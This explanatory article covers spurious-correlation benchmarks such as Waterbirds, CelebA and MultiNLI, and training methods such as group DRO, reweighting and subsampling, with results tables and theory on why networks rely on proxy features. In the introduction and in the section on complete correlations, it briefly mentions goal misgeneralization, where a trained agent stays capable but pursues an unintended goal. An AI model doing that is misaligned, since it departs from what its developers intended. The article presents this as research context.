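# Spurious-correlation benchmarks and group-robust training: what they showed about proxy features, and what AI alignment took from them

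## What is a spurious correlation, and how do Waterbirds and CelebA test for one?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but need not hold where the model is later used. The usual example is a model that distinguishes photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand, so the model can score well by using only the ground, but it will then label a cow in a desert as a camel.

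Starting around 2019, mainstream machine learning researchers built new datasets that expose this failure, such as Waterbirds, and adapted existing ones, such as CelebA, a collection of face photos. They also devised training methods meant to prevent it. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry about a related failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. How much they can learn from the work on birds and faces depends a good deal on what its datasets measure.

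### Features, groups and averages

Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed set. The core feature is the one that defines the label, which is the animal in the example above. A proxy feature, such as the grass, predicts the label in training only because it accompanies the core feature. Researchers also call a proxy a spurious feature or a shortcut, though *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation from a shortcut. The correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on it, so a model can ignore even a strong spurious correlation in its dataset.

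Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so one predicts the other reasonably well even though neither causes the other. Machine learning researchers seldom apply the causal test, and very few of the 65 papers that Bell and Wang first analysed relied on a formal causal definition. The rest objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. So which features count as "core" depends partly on what the developer intends. For example, a set of cow photographs does not itself determine whether a model should recognise the animal or the pasture.

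Standard training takes no account of that intention. Its name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average error on the n training examples as small as possible:

minimize (1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. No term in the sum depends on which feature produced the answer. Developers then usually measure average accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same source. This measure doesn't depend on which feature produced the answers either.

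Researchers divide the examples into groups to see what average accuracy leaves out. Each group holds all the examples with the same label and proxy feature, so two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, while cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

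Worst-group accuracy matters because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in new proportions, for example with many more cows in deserts. Average accuracy is a mean of the group accuracies weighted by these proportions, so as long as the examples within each group stay the same, it cannot fall below the worst group's accuracy. The examples do change when the new data come from somewhere absent from training, such as another hospital. Researchers call good performance on such data domain generalization, and worst-group accuracy on the old groups doesn't guarantee it.

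Failures of this kind were known well before 2019 under various names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists "dataset biases" and "simplicity bias" among them. The cow and camel example comes from 2018 work by Beery and colleagues on recognizing animals in camera-trap photographs. The same year, Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. According to Bell and Wang, they found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image in a slightly different position at each hospital. Also in 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that datasets of sentence pairs contained artifacts of how crowdworkers had written them. These studies found correlations in existing data, and nobody had set the strength of those correlations.

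### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset so that they could control the correlation between bird type and background. They started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs that records each bird's species and marks which pixels belong to the bird. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. They used oceans and natural lakes as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

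Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues instead placed half of each kind of bird on each background, giving 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds per background. If they had kept the training set's 95:5 split, the test set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable estimate. They balanced the validation set, which developers use to choose training settings, in the same way, but warned that a validation set in an ordinary application would be as skewed as the training data.

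### A classifier that ignores the bird

A rule that uses only the background, labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird, correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy might well be pleased with the rule, even though it uses no information about the birds themselves.

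A real network does not follow the background rule completely. In 2020 slides on the paper, Sagawa and colleagues broke down the test errors of a network trained with ERM by group. The table compares these errors with those of the background rule. Its last column shows how many percentage points each group adds to the network's average error, calculated by multiplying the group's error by its share of the training set.

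| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Error of background rule | Error of ERM network | Points added to network's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 100% | 21% | 0.8 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 100% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 0% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Average | 4,795 | 100% | 5% | 3% | 2.7 |

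Comparing the same kind of bird on two backgrounds shows how much the background affects the network. Its error on waterbirds rises from 5% on water to 40% on land, and its error on landbirds rises from 0.4% on land to 21% on water. The background has a large effect, but the network evidently responds to the bird to some extent, since otherwise it would fail on the minority groups every time. Comparing waterbirds with landbirds is less reliable because waterbirds make up under a quarter of the training images, and the network makes more mistakes on them even when the background agrees with the label.

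The last column shows why the average error can stay low even when the network does badly on a small group. Waterbirds on land have eight times the error rate of waterbirds on water, yet they add less than half as much to the average because there are so few of them. If the network had misclassified every waterbird on land, the average error would have risen by only 0.7 points, to about 3.4%.

The average in that table also depends on how the groups are weighted. Because the test set is balanced and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy on each test group and then weight the groups by their shares of the training data. This estimates how the network would do on more data like its training data. If the groups are weighted by their shares of the test set instead, the same four errors average about 13%, and the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to exactly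 50%. Some recent papers, such as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), still weight by training shares, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports plain test accuracy. An average accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weighting was used.

A developer who picks the model with the best average performance may miss its reliance on a proxy, and may even favour a model because of that reliance. For high-dimensional regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that the reliance can improve performance on data like the training data.

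### CelebA and MultiNLI

Waterbirds is visibly artificial, with images such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, so Sagawa and colleagues added two tasks from existing datasets, whose proportions they did not choose. One uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with a list of attributes for each face. The label is hair colour, blond or dark (in effect, anything other than blond), and the proxy feature is gender. The training set has 162,770 images: 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

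These counts show a weaker link between gender and hair colour than between background and bird type in Waterbirds. A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for answering "dark" every time. But gender is still a strong clue when the photograph leaves the hair colour in doubt, because about 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The ERM network in the paper reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group, a larger gap than on Waterbirds, though some of the gap may come from blond hair being the rarer label.

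MultiNLI tests for a spurious correlation in text. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The proxy is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because the crowdworkers' contradictions contain these words unusually often. About 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, and 76% of those are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. ERM's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

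The image tasks in particular are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) counts Waterbirds and CelebA among the "widely used benchmarks" for the problem, although later critics have pointed out flaws in both.

### Correlations with exceptions and without

All three datasets contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, which researchers therefore call incomplete. Waterbirds has only 240 of these minority images, but they distinguish a model that relies on the background from one that relies on the bird, because only the first gets them wrong in training. A complete correlation has no exceptions in the training data. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model that classifies the animal and one that classifies the ground both make no errors. More photographs of the same sort would not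 distinguish the two, but a single labelled picture of a cow in a desert would.

The complete case is an example of underspecification, in which several different models fit the training data equally well but disagree on new data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with what it calls a structural failure, in which the best model for the training data has to use the proxy. In its example from dermatology, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network that diagnosed lesions from the photographs relied strongly on the ink. The doctors may have used information that the photographs lacked, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on those photographs. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right feature fits the training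 data as well as the others do, and training chooses among them more or less arbitrarily. A practical way to tell the two problems apart is to train several models that differ only in their random seed. They should share a structural defect, but under underspecification they can behave quite differently on new data.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made the spurious correlation in Waterbirds complete by keeping only the majority groups. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, note that most research on spurious correlations has dealt with incomplete ones. They argue that complete correlation, which is harder to handle, is the relevant case for AI alignment, and cite goal misgeneralization as an example in which variables that were perfectly correlated in training stop being so afterward.

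Removing the few exceptions from the training data sharply lowers worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same type of network with ERM on the full Waterbirds training set and again without the 240 minority images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 61.6% to 24.5%, for a linear classifier trained on the fixed features of a pretrained vision-language model. Of the existing training methods Roder and Schweighofer compared, only one kept most of its accuracy without the exceptions, falling from 85.7% to 79.1%. That method also uses masks showing where the bird is in each training image, information the labels do not contain.

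## How does group DRO work, and when does it help?

ERM minimizes the average loss, which a group as small as the waterbirds on land barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss on the group where the model currently does worst. Hu and colleagues used the approach in 2018 for data in which label proportions change, and Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 for language models trained on a mixture of text sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. They found that it often helped little with large neural networks unless they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

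### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Developers seldom know exactly what data a model will be used on. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) therefore minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. This set can include every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. That covers many kinds of shift, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that it can produce models optimized for implausible cases. Group DRO uses a narrower set, which contains only mixtures of the known groups. For Waterbirds, this means the same four kinds of image in any proportions.

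Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and let q_g be that group's share of the new data. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and the expected loss on the new data is Σ q_g · L_g(θ). Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the worst case of this sum as small as possible:

minimize over θ: [ maximum over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ) ]

There are infinitely many mixtures q, but the worst one is easy to find. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, and it equals that number when all the weight is on it. The objective therefore reduces to

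minimize over θ: [ maximum over g of L_g(θ) ]

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes the same step geometrically. The possible weights form a simplex (a triangle if there are three groups). The expected loss is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex, where one group has all the weight.

A low worst-group loss therefore protects a model against subpopulation shift, which is useful when the groups' proportions depend partly on how the data happened to be collected. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to medical data in which the groups depend on which tests doctors ordered, and notes that doctors may order different tests as clinical practice changes.

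The guarantee does not cover changes within a group. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group shifted. Group DRO also needs examples from every group, since a group without examples has no loss to minimize. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this rules it out when the correlation is complete. Training also requires a group label for every example, although the finished model does not need these labels.

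### The training algorithm

Ordinary training repeatedly picks an example, computes the gradient of its loss (the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a little the other way. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues does this too, but it also keeps a weight for each group. The weights start out equal, and each step goes as follows:

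1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for each, and then a training example from that group.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, by the usual learning rate multiplied by the group's new weight.

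Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, the step size for the weights is 0.1, and the sampled example has a loss of 2.0. The update multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(0.1 × 2.0), or about 1.221, which raises it to about 0.305. Dividing each weight by their new sum, about 1.055, gives about 0.289 for the sampled group and 0.237 for each of the others.

Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. If the model kept a loss of 2.0 on this group and had no loss on the other three, ten draws from the group would bring its weight to 0.71. Once the model improves on the group, its weight grows more slowly, and groups with higher losses start to catch up. Because the weights depend on all the losses so far, they are steadier than a rule based on the latest loss alone. Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm used such a rule, picking the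 group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm, which in practice processes examples in small batches, takes within 5% of the time that ordinary training takes for the same number of passes through the data.

They also proved that the algorithm converges, provided that the loss is convex in the parameters. (Convex means roughly bowl-shaped: the loss halfway between two settings of the parameters is never more than the average of the losses at those settings.) The proof concerns the average of the parameters over all T steps. If m is the number of groups, the expected gap between this model's worst-group loss and the best achievable one is at most

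2m · √( 10 · (B_Θ² · B_∇² + B_ℓ² · log m) / T )

where the three B terms are upper limits on the size of the parameters, of the gradient and of the loss. The bound shrinks with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many steps, and it grows with the number of groups. Logistic regression satisfies the convexity condition, but neural networks do not. For them the case for the algorithm rests on experiments.

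### Why regularization mattered

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard pretrained image classifier, ResNet50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, on MultiNLI. Both networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example, and researchers usually train them until they do, because this does not seem to hurt average accuracy on new data.

The experiments compared this default with two forms of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One is an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. ResNet50's default λ is 0.0001, and the experiments raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other is early stopping, which here meant training for one pass through Waterbirds instead of 300, one through CelebA instead of 50, and three through MultiNLI instead of 20. The table gives worst-group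 accuracy in percent, as reported in 2019.

| Regularization | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
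| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. ERM already classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve.

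The same point follows from the formulas. Losses are never negative, so if a group makes up a share p of the training data, its average loss is at most the overall average divided by p. Waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training images, so their loss is at most about 86 times the average. If the average loss is 0.001, theirs could still be as high as 0.086, but every group's loss goes to zero as the average does. A network that reaches zero has therefore minimized both the average loss and the worst-group loss. The group weights also stop changing, because the update multiplies them by exp(0), which is 1.

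The ERM network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but got 40% of the worst group's test images wrong, so it had largely memorized the exceptions. Group DRO acts only on the training loss, which is close to zero for memorized examples, so it has little effect on them.

The Waterbirds results do not entirely fit this account. Group DRO gained 17 points there under the default settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. The argument shows only that a network that fits the training data perfectly is optimal under both objectives. Many different networks fit the data perfectly, and the group weights probably influence which one training reaches.

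When strong regularization prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Errors on the small groups add the least to the average loss that ERM minimizes, so an ERM network tends to make its errors there. With the strong L2 penalty, the ERM network on Waterbirds classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly. Its average test accuracy was 95.7%, barely above the 95.0% accuracy on the training images of a rule that uses only the background. Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA. Regularization combined with group DRO gave worst-group test accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

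With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's. The right form of regularization depended on the network, since stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

These results assume that the developer has chosen the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested that assumption by training another CelebA model with the gender labels replaced by a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and a double chin. Combined with hair colour, these attributes made 64 groups. The model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. So group DRO can still help when the groups are somewhat wrong, as long as one of the attributes is closely related to the actual proxy.

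### The group adjustment

Even with a strong penalty, small groups did worse on new data than their training loss suggested. In the Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on n_g, its number of training examples:

minimize over θ: [ maximum over g of ( L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ) ]

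The term is a rough estimate of how much higher a group's loss will be on new data. Its form comes from statistical bounds in which this gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The constant C is a setting that the developer tunes. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, the additions are:

- about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land,
- 0.15 for the 184 landbirds on water,
- 0.06 for the 1,057 waterbirds on water,
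- 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Waterbirds on land therefore count as the worst group until their training loss is about 0.23 below that of landbirds on land. Adding the same terms to ERM would not affect training, because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting the error by more than a third, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Some drop in average accuracy is to be expected, because even if the loss on waterbirds on land fell to zero, their adjusted loss would stay at 0.27, so reducing the loss on landbirds on land below 0.23 would not improve the objective. With C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 examples and the gaps between training and test accuracy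 varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

### Upweighting with fixed weights

An older and simpler alternative to group DRO is to fix the weights in advance, making each group's weight inversely proportional to its size so that all groups count equally. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling every group equally often. Their group DRO algorithm would do the same, apart from the size of its steps, if its weights stayed at their starting values, so the comparison tests whether adjusting the weights during training helps. They tuned all methods over the same range of penalties, stopped each at its best point on the validation set, and measured worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

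| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM, and the remaining differences are not large compared with the uncertainty. Group DRO clearly beat upweighting only on MultiNLI, where upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasized the rare group. Equal sampling uses each entailment example with a negation word about 23 times as often as ordinary training would, regardless of the network's loss on it.

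Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold, there is a fixed weighting whose minimizers include the group DRO solution. Without convexity, fixed weights may not match group DRO. Even in the convex case, finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

Without convexity, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the group DRO solution. Their counterexample has two data points and a model with a single parameter. One setting of the parameter suits the first point but has a loss of 1.0 on the second, and another setting does the reverse. A compromise between them has a worst-case loss of 0.6, so group DRO selects it. Suppose for simplicity that each lopsided setting has zero loss on the point it suits, and that the compromise has a loss of 0.6 on both points. With equal weights, either lopsided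 setting has a weighted loss of 0.5, which is lower than the compromise's 0.6. With unequal weights, one of the lopsided settings has an even lower loss, so no weighting selects the compromise.

This situation cannot arise with a convex loss, because the setting halfway between the two lopsided ones would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points and so do better than the compromise. The example proves that fixed weights can fail for a network, but not how often they do. In the 2019 results, they failed on one of three datasets.

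### The case for plain balancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO was necessary. They tested two ways of balancing the groups. The first samples every group equally often, as in Sagawa and colleagues' upweighting. The second, subsampling, discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, 224 in all, or less than 5% of the training set. Subsampling also removes the spurious correlation, since each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

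They compared these methods on the three datasets described earlier and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, where the proxy is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
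|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling, while subsampling averages 82.2%. In a statistical test, the three group-based methods differed significantly only on MultiNLI. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO.

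The ERM row is perhaps more surprising, with scores of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 63.7% and 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison. The method was the same, so the difference presumably comes from searching more settings and choosing among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Careful tuning of ERM could therefore provide much of the advantage that group DRO appeared to have in 2019, though such tuning needs group labels in the validation set.

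Idrissi and colleagues also confirmed that regularization matters. When they considered only weakly regularized models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Theory offers an explanation for linear classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Removing examples, however, can move that boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for this kind of classifier, discarding data to balance the groups reduces the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails (extreme examples are fairly common).

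MultiNLI is the exception, where both papers found group DRO well ahead. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the proxy helps little on most of the data and the network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest discards all but 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs to remove a mild correlation. Group DRO can keep all the data and raise a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

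Balancing can also fail, especially when developers balance the labels instead of the groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, discarded data until both labels were equally common. This helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Sampling both labels equally often avoided that problem, but on CelebA and CivilComments worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the few minority examples, which appeared repeatedly in training.

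### Later comparisons

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the later comparisons, broadly supports Idrissi and colleagues. It compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, using over 10,000 trained models. When group labels were available, no method of using them was best on every dataset. Weighting the loss by group beat group DRO on Waterbirds, 86.9% to 78.6%, but lost to it on MultiNLI, 68.8% to 76.0%. On CelebA and CivilComments the two were within two points of each other. Averaged over these four datasets, loss weighting was about one point ahead. ERM scored 69.1% on Waterbirds in this study, 16 points less than in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, so differences of a few points between methods in separate papers mean very little.

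Group DRO and reweighting also seem to respond to the same property of a dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) measures how difficult a spurious correlation makes a task by comparing an ERM model with a reweighted one. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave results that correlated almost perfectly with the original ones.

Newer methods have overtaken group DRO on the image datasets. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, against 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. Their method builds on group DRO, keeping its worst-group loss and adding terms that act on the network's internal representation of the image.

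Group DRO's results are less encouraging when minority examples are scarce. Delzer and Bender used small datasets with very strong correlations and kept the validation data as skewed as the training data, unlike in Waterbirds. They found that tuning became unreliable with so few minority examples. When they used group DRO to correct networks that had already learned the proxy, it generally did worse than methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. They note that a large network can memorize a handful of minority examples, the same weakness Sagawa and colleagues had identified in 2019.

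Last-layer retraining provides further evidence that group balance matters more than the particular objective. This method trains a network with ERM, then replaces its final layer with a new one trained on held-out data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version that used equal numbers of examples from each group reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, ahead of group DRO on both. The experiments in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the benefit came from group balance, and not from using data that the network had not yet fitted, as the researchers first suspected. Retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set did not improve on ERM.

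Last-layer retraining leaves all the earlier layers as ERM trained them, so it can work only if those layers already represent both the bird and the background. When it works, it shows that the ERM network had learned to represent the bird but relied too heavily on the background.

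## Why do networks rely on the proxy when the right feature is available?

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label of every image, so a network could classify the whole training set correctly without using the background, but trained networks still use it. Researchers have attributed this to the size of the model, how easily a network can extract each feature, and the geometry of the solution that training approaches. Experiments in 2022 showed that networks had often learned the core feature but given it too little weight.

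### Large models and memorized exceptions

Group DRO worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA only with strong regularization, which suggests that a model's capacity to fit its training data is part of the problem. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model is overparameterized when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They gave each group equal total weight in the loss. For CelebA, they trained a convolutional network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they ran the images through a fixed pretrained network and trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features.

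Larger models had lower average error on both datasets but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images, while networks wide enough to make no training errors misclassified over 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 random features. No model that fit the training data perfectly got below 42.4%.

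One explanation is that large networks favor the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorize. A small model cannot memorize the examples where the proxy fails, and errors on them add heavily to the loss once they carry extra weight, so it has to use the core feature. A large model can reach zero training error either by using the proxy and memorizing those exceptions, or by using the core feature and memorizing whichever examples are too noisy to classify that way. In Waterbirds, the background rule fails on 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%). If the network's features left the bird hard to recognize in more than 240 images, using the background would require less memorization.

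Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear classifier with one core feature, one proxy and many noise features. The noise in different examples is nearly unrelated, so the classifier can memorize one example by adding weight along that example's noise, which hardly changes its scores on the others. Each memorized example makes the weight vector longer. The vector's squared length grows with the number of exceptions to the proxy if the classifier uses the proxy, but with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy core feature. Logistic regression on separable data converges to the direction of the shortest weight vector that fits every example, so it uses the proxy when exceptions are rare. With at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, and under some conditions on the noise, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when there are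 enough noise features, whereas it can be below 1/4 without them.

This also explains why discarding data can work better than upweighting. Upweighting minority examples does not change the smallest-norm classifier that fits all the training data, but removing majority examples means a classifier that uses the core feature has fewer noisy examples to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with upweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

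However, model size cannot be the whole explanation. Without upweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so overparameterization mainly explains why upweighting stops working. The theory also requires the core feature to be noisier than the proxy. In simulations with 3,000 examples, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group only if the proxy was informative enough relative to the core feature and the majority groups were large enough.

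### Simple features and available features

Another explanation is that networks learn the proxy more easily than the right feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) surveys such cases. In one well-known case, image classifiers rely on an object's texture where people rely on its shape, so a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's, can mislead them.

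In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A linear feature, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece. A five-slab feature, whose values alternate between the classes in five bands, needs four. One of their datasets had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which determined the label on its own. To find which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroys its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together did not change it. The networks still relied only on the linear feature when noise limited it to 95% accuracy, although the slab features would have allowed 100%.

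They found the same result with images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks used only the digit to classify the images. Averaging the predictions of several networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

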